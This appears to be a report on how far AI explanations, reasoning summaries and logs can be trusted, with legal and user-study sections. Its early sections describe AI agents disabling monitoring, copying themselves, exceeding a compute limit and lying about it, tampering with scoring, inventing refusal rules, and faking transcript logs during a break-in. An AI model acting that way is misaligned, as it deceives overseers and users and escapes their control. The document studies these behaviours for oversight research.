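| Disabled what it took to be a monitoring system | 4% | 0% | 5% | 98% |
| Tried to copy itself elsewhere | 2% | 0% | 2% | 100% |

The newer model misbehaved about as often as its predecessor but almost always denied it or made up an explanation. Some of these percentages must rest on very few cases, since Apollo has few chances to question a model about copying itself if it tries to do so only 2 per cent of the time. Apollo also designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour. But when Apollo gave o1 a goal without telling it to pursue the goal strongly, the model still altered data 6 per cent of the time and misled Apollo about it in 95 per cent of those cases.

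Apollo couldn't read o1's reasoning trace, so Apollo's account of why the model acted as it did comes from short summaries that it prompted the model to write. The figures for denial are better supported, because Apollo could compare what the model said with what it had done in the test environment.

For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gives an example from Apollo but does not say how often such behaviour occurs. An agent was given 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent job, and told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500 for a second agent, which then ran the job. When a system administrator asked about the unusual use of credits, the agent falsely said that it had stayed within the original limit and invented another reason why the job had succeeded. OpenAI calls such behaviour relatively harmless but warns everyday users that a model's statements and actions can differ.

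A user who tries to check an agent's report might use evidence that the agent has altered. OpenAI also describes tests of o3 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In one task, o3 had to make a piece of graphics-chip software run faster. In 5 of 24 experiments, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, in some cases by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded a tiny running time. If an agent did this on a real job and reported a huge improvement, the user could rerun the timer and get the same false figure.

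Misreporting seems to be much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI had GPT-4o read the traces and answers for about 100,000 invented ChatGPT requests and flag any in which o1-preview knowingly misled the user. GPT-4o flagged 180, or 0.17 per cent. In about half of these, o1-preview had made up a rule, such as a ban on helping with university applications, and withheld information because of it. In another 43, it had made something up and its trace suggested that it knew.

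The true rate of deception may be higher than 0.17 per cent. GPT-4o judged 92 per cent of cases correctly on a small set that OpenAI had prepared. It flagged only 180 cases in the larger test, so it can't have raised many false alarms there, but it may have missed a larger number of deceptions. The figures also come from answers and follow-up questions, not from agents' closing reports. To measure how often those reports are false, someone would have to compare many of them with logs of what the agents did.

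### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

An agent may also be able to falsify its logs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

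OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, each attacking a target program through a particular flaw. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared system that they used to install software, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents expected an automated grader to read the record of their actions and reject any solution that hadn't used the intended flaw, although OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. Some therefore worked out how to make the record show one command while the computer ran another.

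In one trial, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent. All the fakes they found were small, obvious trials. But the automated search missed some cases that the investigators later found, and METR couldn't rule out better fakes. Checking an agent's report against a log is reliable only if the agent can't tamper with the log.

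The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to read, as well as the transcripts, which were often many millions of tokens long. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens (about 750,000 words), one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years. So agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, did most of the reading. They looked for patterns, picked out passages for the investigators and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators found these pages hard to follow. They spot-checked them where they could, but said they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent.

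Some of the findings don't depend much on the agents' judgement. To check whether they had enough of the evidence, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The method is simple enough for a reader to assess, though it depends on the investigators matching each message to its author correctly.

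Findings that require interpretation are less reliable. While preparing an early chart, an analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended on the criteria used. An automated search found that at least 20 per cent of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50 per cent. The investigators themselves first mistook "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

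The analysis agents also tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the incident, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR didn't see either analysis agent plainly lie, but it worries that its report may be too charitable to the attackers or exaggerate how well they cooperated.

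About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it can't rule out that its analysis agents misled it deliberately. A simpler explanation for the charitable summaries is that a model tends to find its own kind of reasoning sensible, which would fit the shared mistakes that Goel and colleagues measured. Using another company's model for some of the reading might have helped, though perhaps not by much, because models from different companies make many of the same errors. METR thinks a person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but nobody could have done the work in six days without the agents.

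The evidence is therefore stronger for some of METR's conclusions than for others. The number of messages comes from counting entries on the message board. The conclusion that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the grader, and not to steal answers, is a judgement about motive based on passages the analysis agents helped to select. METR reflects this difference by writing that the attack "seemed" to have this motive.

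Outside readers can't repeat the analysis, because OpenAI holds the data. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let METR publish only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had more than 100. The public report marks paraphrased excerpts with curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own. OpenAI also chose the dates to cover, and its choice excluded the agents' use of other message boards since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

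METR took no payment for the work, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It says OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its substantive claims.

Public accounts shortened the findings further. Redwood Research's own brief version kept the limits on scope and warned readers that the full report contained much more. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that three researchers had spent six days on a 91-page report, and that no law had required OpenAI to make so much public. *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, a trade-press article in SC Media UK, kept the main figures but introduced them as the results of the researchers' "review" of the messages and transcripts,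 so a reader would naturally picture three people reading them. The headline also goes further than METR, which gave 1,200 as the number of agents that used the message board. Most messages there shared ways to cheat, but some agents were working together on the solutions that the test intended.

### An announcement and the paper behind it

The change of emphasis can begin with the researchers themselves. Anthropic presented its natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into readable descriptions, in both a technical paper and an announcement for general readers. In the paper's abstract, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the descriptions "read as plausible interpretations of model internals", then report the results of their quantitative tests. The announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text"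 and introduces the method as one that "does speak for itself—literally".

These phrases make different claims, because a plausible interpretation may be false, while text that contains Claude's thoughts would have to be true. Reconstruction scoring doesn't establish that. Anthropic makes the same shift when it reports results in the announcement. It writes that, according to the descriptions, Claude "is aware that it is being evaluated" on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The researchers had counted transcripts in which descriptions mentioned an evaluation. Šekrst and Geld's objection about artificial-looking prompts applies to this comparison too. Anthropic also writes that the descriptions "revealed" that a model was thinking about how to avoid detection after it cheated on a task. "Suggested", the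 word it uses elsewhere in the announcement, would have matched the evidence better.

Anthropic also reports that the method "succeeded" in an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and auditors then tried to work out the motive. Auditors with the autoencoder found it 12 to 15 per cent of the time, even without access to the training data that had caused it, while auditors with other tools found it less than 3 per cent of the time. The new method was a large improvement, but auditors using it still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. Anthropic gives the figures straight after the claim and calls the game a toy model, so a careful reader can judge the result.

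The announcement does include the most important caveat, that descriptions can be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a description that attributed a phrase about a white jacket to a text that didn't contain it, and repeats the paper's warning about claims that nobody can check against the text. But these caveats come near the end, well after the claims they qualify. Late warnings had less effect on Hu's model checkers, and human readers who stop early won't see them.

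In coverage of the announcement cited by Šekrst and Geld, the Japanese site GIGAZINE wrote that the method converts the thoughts of AI models into language, and the Chinese site 36Kr wrote that it reveals the actual thoughts of large models. They say this vocabulary comes from the announcement and doesn't appear in the technical paper. They worry that a regulator who has read such coverage will treat a description as testimony, or treat the lack of an incriminating description as proof of innocence. The second mistake could do more harm. Šekrst and Geld point out that each of Anthropic's autoencoders reads only one layer of the model, so its descriptions can miss whatever the model represents at other layers.

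Outsiders can check part of this work. Anthropic published its training code, along with autoencoders for several open-weight models that anyone can try online. Researchers including Denamganaï, and Torrielli and colleagues, have since tested autoencoders of this kind. Claude's activations remain private, so outsiders can't check the 26 per cent figure in the same way.

### Explanations that the law requires

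Companies publish reasoning summaries and announcements by choice. In the European Union, a person subject to an automated decision can have a legal right to an explanation, and a 2025 case clarified what that explanation must contain.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract worth €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, CK's credit score was good, so the score alone could hardly explain the refusal. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by failing to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the company had to do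 in practice.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the CJEU's press office, summarises the Court's answer. The organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person challenge the decision and understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm isn't concise or intelligible. According to the legal news site Mondaq, a detailed description of the steps isn't enough either.

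These requirements combine several properties that researchers test separately. "Actually applied" requires faithfulness, so a sensible rationale that played no part in the decision wouldn't be enough. The explanation must also be concise, which rules out disclosing everything, the safest way to be faithful. Yampolskiy's lender, for example, couldn't satisfy the Court by listing all 100 of its weights.

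The Court suggested that an explanation could tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. For example, a lender might say, "If your income had been €2,000 higher, we would have approved the loan." Such a statement is short, and anyone with access to the system can test it by rerunning the assessment with the higher income. The altered-question tests of models' reasoning use the same idea.

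But many such statements can be true at once. For example, a different postcode might also have changed the result, and the lender might prefer not to say so. The statement about income would be accurate, but the applicant wouldn't learn the fact most worth challenging. The Court's requirement that organisations explain which data they used should prevent this if it is enforced.

The Court also ruled that a company claiming the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the protected information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Countries can't simply exempt trade secrets. On this point, the Court considered a provision of Austria's Data Protection Act, according to datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog.

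The person may still receive only a summary, but an outsider with legal powers can compare it with the source. This check may be slow in practice. Mondaq expects further questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and a heavier burden on the authorities. No comparable arrangement exists for the reasoning summaries in ChatGPT or Claude.

The press release is also a summary, and a good example of how to label one. The press office marks it as unofficial and not binding on the Court, says where to find the full judgment, and explains that the Court interprets the law while the national court settles the dispute.

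The judgment concerned a credit score. A lender that let a language model decide would find it harder to comply. The easiest explanation to give would be the model's reasoning summary, but a second model would have written that summary from a trace the lender couldn't read, and the trace might omit the deciding fact. If an authority then asked for the underlying reasoning, a lender using Claude would have only the encrypted copy and would presumably need Anthropic to decrypt it. The lender could still do what the Court suggested. It could change the applicant's income, rerun the model (several times if its answers varied), and report whether the decision changed.

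## How explanations and summaries affect people's judgement

A refused applicant uses a lender's explanation to decide whether to challenge the refusal, and a council uses a summary to decide whether to buy the heat pump. An explanation helps people if it leads them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If they accept more of both, it has only made them more likely to agree. Researchers can test this by showing people both right and wrong answers, some with explanations and some without.

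### Eight exam problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave each participant eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They chose the problems so that four of the answers were wrong. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. They earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

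The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, which differed in what came with the question:

- the answer alone
- the answer and R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of that trace, which GPT-4o-mini wrote in fewer than 250 words
- the answer and an argument that it was right, written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3
- the answer and arguments on both sides, also by DeepSeek-V3.

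| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

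*False trust* is the share of the answers a person judged correct that are in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The percentages for the group that saw only the answer are consistent with 110 accepted answers, of which 52 (47.3 per cent) were wrong. Half of all the answers were wrong, so this group did barely better than the 50 per cent that someone would average by accepting everything or tossing a coin.

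False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. If the same people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers from an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, their false trust would fall to about 9 per cent, although they would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Low false trust may therefore reflect an accurate model rather than careful readers.

### What the figures support

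Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. In their figures, however, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. They attribute this in a footnote to participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned people to conditions at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

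Palod and colleagues also claim in their abstract that traces and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers whether or not the answers were right. This was true of one-sided arguments, but traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. The researchers also claim that only arguments on both sides led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone, but the summary also did this, to a lesser extent.

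Most of these differences are too small to mean much. Each condition produced about 200 judgements. The gap between the highest and lowest false trust is 6.4 points, and its standard error would be about 6.7 points even if the judgements were independent. They weren't, because each person made eight and four of the problems were the same for everyone. The gap in accuracy is 6.6 points, and reliably detecting a difference of that size would take nearly 900 judgements in each condition. The main text reports no significance tests. The accuracy figures also seem to leave out one or two participants whom the other columns include, which changes some of the figures by about a point.

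People who read the trace accepted more right answers, and this increase is better supported, at a little over two standard errors, but it is one of many comparisons. The experiment therefore can't show that explanations mislead people or that arguments on both sides protect them. It does suggest that explanations helped only modestly with problems people couldn't solve, because even the best groups correctly judged only six answers in ten.

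### Explanations that feel helpful

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes to 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments, 72 per cent of the two-sided ones, 64 per cent of the summaries and 57 per cent of the traces. But DeepSeek-V3 wrote the one-sided arguments after seeing only the question and R1's answer, so these arguments contained no evidence about R1's reasoning. Participants were probably rating how plausible the explanations sounded.

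People accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent of the time when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct less often in the first case (56 per cent against 67 per cent). Palod and colleagues suggest that unhelpful traces tended to come with wrong answers, so readers were often right to distrust them. Some participants may instead have decided that the answer was wrong and then called the trace unhelpful.

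If a muddled trace warns readers that an answer is wrong, a summariser that tidies the trace removes the warning. The results for summaries fit this idea. People judged 57 per cent of answers correctly when they found the summary helpful and 58 per cent when they didn't, so their impression of a summary was almost no help in judging the answer.

The paper includes one trace and its summary in enough detail to compare them. The problem asks for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1 used a rule that removes the 1 + eˣ, which works because x² cos x has the same value at x and at −x. R1 proved the rule in a few lines of the trace, but GPT-4o-mini left the proof out of the summary, so a reader who didn't know the rule couldn't check it. GPT-4o-mini also wrongly called the whole expression symmetric, although its value is about 0.39 at x = −1 and 0.15 at x = 1. R1's answer was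 right, but a careful reader of the summary would have had a reason to doubt it and no proof to settle the doubt.

### Convincing reasons for false claims

Other experiments give stronger evidence that explanations persuade people. According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendations, correct or not. Kim and colleagues found the same in 2025 for language models' explanations. In that study, people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies.

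In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the verdict it supports. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason. The researchers produced reasons for the wrong verdicts by having GPT-3, an early language model, complete "This is true because" for false headlines and "This is false because" for true ones.

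A wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased both effects by a little under half, moving ratings a further 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and the difference may not mean that falsehoods are inherently more persuasive. If people's first ratings leaned towards the truth, a wrong explanation had more room to change them.

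The researchers also checked whether each reason was logically valid, meaning that it would establish the verdict if it were true. For false headlines, people's belief was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive reason was invalid. For true headlines, the effect was of similar size but could be due to chance. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic might protect them. But a valid argument can start from a false premise, so a checker that rejected only invalid explanations would let the more convincing deceptions through.

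People who did well on a test of reflective thinking showed no detectable resistance to the deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. The explanations came from an old model, and the researchers selected the best of them, so the size of these effects may be different with current systems.

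### Wrong reasons for right answers

Measuring false trust misses the harm that an explanation does when the answer is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) looked for that harm in *Don't Be Fooled* by asking 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants first classified six buildings alone, then 12 in one of four conditions, and finally six more alone. The AI's advice was always correct, but for one group GPT-4o explained it by describing features of the wrong style.

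| Help during the middle stage | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While they had help, people given wrong explanations did worse than people given correct ones, even though both groups got the same advice. Presumably, some of those given wrong explanations noticed that the reasons didn't fit and so rejected good advice.

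The evidence of lasting harm is weaker than the abstract suggests. Afterwards, people who had seen wrong explanations classified 63 per cent of buildings correctly, compared with 73 per cent for those who had seen correct ones, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.085). The group that had seen wrong explanations did about as well as people who had received advice with no explanation, and better than people who had received no help. Spitzer and colleagues say their data don't support their hypothesis about this test.

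The harm was clearer when participants had to describe each style in their own words. Participants given wrong explanations scored about eight points lower than those given only advice, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.046). This matters most to people who use an AI to learn. A medical student could get a series of correct diagnoses from a model, with wrong reasons for them, and would have no failed cases to prompt them to check those reasons.

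### Training on approval

Models can also learn to be convincing. In 2024, Wen and colleagues studied a common training method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of, without telling it to deceive anyone. After the training, the model was no more accurate, but people who had a few minutes to check each answer accepted more of the wrong ones.

In 2025, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more likely to agree with the user. Palod and colleagues suspect that training for approval also explains why participants liked DeepSeek-V3's one-sided arguments so much. They didn't test this, which would have required comparing the model's arguments with those it wrote before such training. Still, participants preferred the arguments least connected with R1's reasoning, so users' ratings are a poor guide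 to which explanations a company should train its models to write.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Explanations do help in some experiments. Researchers led by Vasconcelos suspected that people often ignore explanations because checking one takes as much effort as doing the task. They tested this with mazes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from the university's AI institute. An AI proposed the exit from a maze, sometimes wrongly, and online workers decided whether to accept it. Some saw no explanation. Others saw one of these:

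- written turn-by-turn directions
- a picture of the maze with the AI's route in red
- the same picture, with the red line stopping where the route hit a wall
- the same picture, with the route red up to the wall and blue after it.

The written directions didn't reduce *overreliance* (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong) at any level of difficulty. Following them was as much work as solving the maze. Pictures that showed the route crossing a wall reduced overreliance, especially in the hardest mazes, and they helped more when the crossing was easier to see. No explanation made a difference in easy mazes, where people could find the exit themselves. In another experiment, overreliance also fell when workers could earn a bonus for correct answers. The article gives no figures for the size of these effects.

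This may be why explanations helped people so little in judging exam problems. For someone who can't do the integral, following two pages of calculus is about as hard as solving it.

The successful pictures also showed a route that the software had already checked, since it needed the positions of the walls to stop the line at one. Most explanations lack this advantage. For an answer about a drug dose or a loan, there is often no software that can do such a check. The closest equivalents are parts of an explanation that a reader can check against something outside it, such as a quotation from a named source or a figure from last year's gas bill. That may be why the sources in Kim and colleagues' study helped.

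### The difficulty of reading full traces

A full trace gives readers more to check than a summary does, and in Palod and colleagues' table, people who read the full trace did at least as well as any other group. But few people will read one. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 that writes more than 15,000 tokens on average for a maths question, which would take about 45 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

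Much of a model's written reasoning can be repetition. In one problem, Felder and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 how many years passed between the end of a truce in 1410 and a peace treaty in 1422. The model used 88 per cent of its steps to check and refine its work, although a reader needs only one subtraction to see how it got 12.

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find the errors in a trace. Many found the trace too long, repetitive and badly organised. Four said they couldn't connect conclusions to their premises because the model kept correcting itself and changing direction. Some checked claims with a web search or their own knowledge. Participants wanted something shorter that highlighted the assumptions and turning points, which a summariser can easily leave out.

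Felder and colleagues built a tool that divides a model's reasoning trace into phases, labels each with a one-sentence summary, and lets the reader click through to the original text. They tested two layouts against plain text with 18 people, asking questions such as what the model's strategy was and when it became confident. Both layouts helped participants understand the reasoning more accurately and with less perceived effort. The three problems were easy enough for participants to solve themselves, so the experiment can't show whether the tool helps people judge answers they couldn't otherwise check.

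Readers can check the summary because the original is one click away. The reasoning summaries in commercial chatbots mostly can't be checked. Readers still rely on the summary to decide where to click. All four experts who tried an early version of the tool read the summaries first and then looked at selected details. If the summary of the council's trace left out radiators, a councillor would have little reason to open the part about them.

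Chen and colleagues tried to solve this with software that flags suspicious steps. It uses web searches to test factual claims and a logic program to test whether each step follows from earlier ones. On 13 traces that people had checked sentence by sentence, the software found 80 per cent of the errors, but only 31 per cent of the sentences it flagged contained one. Sixteen people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 for finding errors, but the study had no comparison group using plain text.

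One of those users found an error that a summary would probably have hidden. The question was how many times a particular baseball player had batted in 1977. Early in the trace, the model gave some statistics from memory and marked them as uncertain. Later it repeated them as established facts, without any new evidence. The user noticed this by tracing the answer back to the first mention. A summariser that relied on the end of the trace could have reported the statistics as facts without misquoting anything.

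### Arguments on both sides

Showing readers the case against an answer as well as the case for it should make them less likely to be swayed toward one side. Palod and colleagues compare this to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths and weaknesses. People accepted wrong answers 11 percentage points less often when given arguments on both sides than when given the one-sided argument, and right answers 6 points less often. This is roughly consistent with readers becoming more cautious and slightly more discerning, but the numbers are too small to be sure of either.

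The objections can be weak. When DeepSeek-V3 had to write reasons why R1's correct answer to the integral might be wrong, it wrote that someone might misapply the symmetry rule, forget a factor of a half or get a minus sign wrong. None of this was evidence that R1 had made these mistakes, and a model could write a similar list about almost any calculation. Such objections can make readers doubt every answer equally, so they accept fewer wrong answers without getting better at telling which answers are wrong.

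Other remedies have had the same weakness. According to Palod and colleagues, Bo and colleagues found that several interventions reduced people's reliance on wrong advice but didn't make them rely on AI more appropriately overall. Zhang and colleagues found that displaying an AI's confidence brought people's trust closer to its accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell which answers were wrong among those with the same confidence.

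Objections should help more when they come from someone trying to find the actual flaw. This may partly explain why human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments improved after reading debates but not after hearing from a single advocate. A trace can also supply specific objections, because the model may have raised them itself. The council's trace, for example, contained the warning about the hall's old radiators, so a summariser told to include the strongest doubt in the trace would have had a real one to report. None of these experiments tested that instruction.

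Another approach makes people do more of the reasoning themselves. Danry and colleagues describe experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that limited people's access to an AI's recommendation. This reduced overreliance, but people found it more demanding. Danry and colleagues also describe work in which an AI turned its explanation into questions. People were better at spotting logically flawed statements this way than when they read explanations from an AI that was always correct.

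### When a summary helps and when it persuades

Whether a summary helps may depend on what the reader already knows. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each problem whether they knew how to solve it. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, those who read the summary judged 79 per cent of answers correctly and had the lowest false trust of any group, at 21 per cent. Among people who thought they might solve the problem given time, those who read the summary judged only 52 per cent correctly, the lowest figure for any type of explanation. The pattern is only suggestive, because some of these groups probably made only a few dozen judgements. A plausible explanation is that a summary can remind an expert of a method they can check, while a reader who half remembers the method may recognise the steps and think they have checked them.

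A reader can also check a summary carefully and still be misled. Anyone on the village council can redo the arithmetic in the one-page summary, and each correct step would reasonably make a councillor more confident in the £200 saving. But the saving depends on the figure of 3.4 units of heat per unit of electricity, which the model had guessed and the council can't check from the summary.

The summary would have helped if it had identified the uncertain figure and made it easy to check: "The efficiency figure of 3.4 is a guess. Below about 2.8 the heat pump costs more to run than gas, and your small radiators could bring it down to 2.5." The council could then ask a heating engineer what figure to expect with its existing radiators, without needing to understand heat pumps itself.

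## How to test an explanation, or a method for grading explanations

A company that wanted its summaries to keep warnings like the one about the radiators could have a model grade them, and train its summariser on the grades. It would first need to know whether high grades went to summaries that kept their warnings, or to ones that were long or sounded confident. Five precautions help to find out:

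1. Say which property the grade should measure before looking at any scores.
2. Include explanations known to lack that property.
3. Compare the grader with a trivial rule, such as "longer is better".
4. Keep back some cases that nobody used to design or adjust the grader.
5. Take the correct grades from a person or a different model, and not from the grader itself.

### Pictures that ignored the model

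The best-known test of this kind concerns image classifiers, programs that name what a photograph shows. A *saliency map* is a version of the photograph in which the brightest points are meant to be the ones that most affected the classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's learned settings with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and checked whether its maps changed. In another test, they trained a classifier on photographs with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels. A map that explains a classifier should change in both cases.

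Some methods passed. Others, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that barely changed when the researchers randomised the layers nearest the output, although the network could no longer recognise anything. These maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but a simple edge detector, which doesn't use a classifier at all, produced similar pictures.

The maps would have passed inspection by eye, so the test needed a case known to be bad (the ruined classifier) and a trivial method to compare against (the edge detector). Heap and colleagues used the same idea when they found that automated labels for a random network's features scored about as well as labels for a trained network's. The check can only rule methods out, because a map may change along with the classifier and still describe it wrongly.

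### Choosing the property

Two methods for grading explanations can give conflicting results because one is bad or because they measure different things. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) had two open-weight models classify texts, cite words from them as evidence, and explain each decision either in the language of the text or in English. When Qwen2.5-7B judged whether one Bengali sentence follows from another, the words it cited overlapped more with those people had chosen when it explained its decisions in English (0.51, where 1 is a perfect match) than in Bengali (0.38). But in Hindi, hiding the cited words changed only 46 per cent of its answers when it explained them in English, compared with 72 per cent when it explained them in Hindi.

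A grader that measures agreement with people would therefore tend to score the English explanations higher, while one that hides words would score the others higher. The overlap score is closer to a measure of plausibility, and the hiding test to a measure of faithfulness.

The direction of disagreements between classifiers can help distinguish a difference in definition from random error. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young's two main classifiers disagreed on 885 of the 2,034 traces in which a professor's opinion had changed the answer. In 883 of these, only the looser classifier counted the trace as acknowledging the opinion, and in the other 2, only the stricter one did. Random errors would have been split more evenly.

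### Explanations known to be unfaithful

Random text is a poor test of a grader because almost any grader can reject it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead produced fluent explanations that they had good reason to think were unfaithful. For example, they prompted one copy of a model with the false claim that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy with the false claim that she is a lawyer. Both copies should then say no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. "No, she is a researcher" would be a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer but an unfaithful one of the second's.

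Zaman and Srivastava scored such pairs with seven existing measures of faithfulness, including several that corrupt the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. They counted how often each measure gave the faithful explanation the higher score. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and no measure beat that for both models on all four kinds of task. The most reliable measure, which rewords the reasoning, was significantly above 50 per cent in five of eight measurements. Another scored 94 per cent with one model and 32 per cent with the other on the same task.

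Some measures did less badly than their scores suggest, because Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures. Measures that give only a yes or a no often scored both explanations the same, so two of them ended up between 0 and 8 per cent. A coin tossed separately for each explanation would put the faithful one ahead only 25 per cent of the time. The edits also didn't always implant the false facts. In the task with the 94 and 32 per cent scores, the edited models gave the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the other in fewer than half of the pairs, so some of the "correct" answers there may be wrong.

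Researchers who propose new measures have started to run similar checks. Liu and colleagues measured how much each step relies on earlier steps that don't support it. To test their score, they deliberately introduced this hidden reliance and confirmed that the score rose. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compares two models whose ranking on an outside criterion was already known. The models differed by a statistically significant amount on all of its measures, but one measure ranked them in the wrong order, an error that a check for significance alone would have missed.

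### A benchmark for spotting unfaithful reasoning

All these checks depend on knowing which explanation is faithful, and nobody knows this for ordinary reasoning traces. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked people to label whether such traces were faithful.

They collected more than 1,000 traces from four models answering questions about logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each trace separately, discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and discarded those they couldn't settle. They marked over 300 traces as unfaithful. Since they couldn't observe the models' computations, they looked for visible signs, such as reasons that seemed invented to fit an answer already chosen. The most common sign was a skipped step, at 24 per cent.

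Their labels are consistent, with κ between 0.81 and 0.97, as one would expect after discussion and discards, but this doesn't show that the labels are right about the models. For example, a trace that skips a step may accurately record the reasoning of a model that skipped it too.

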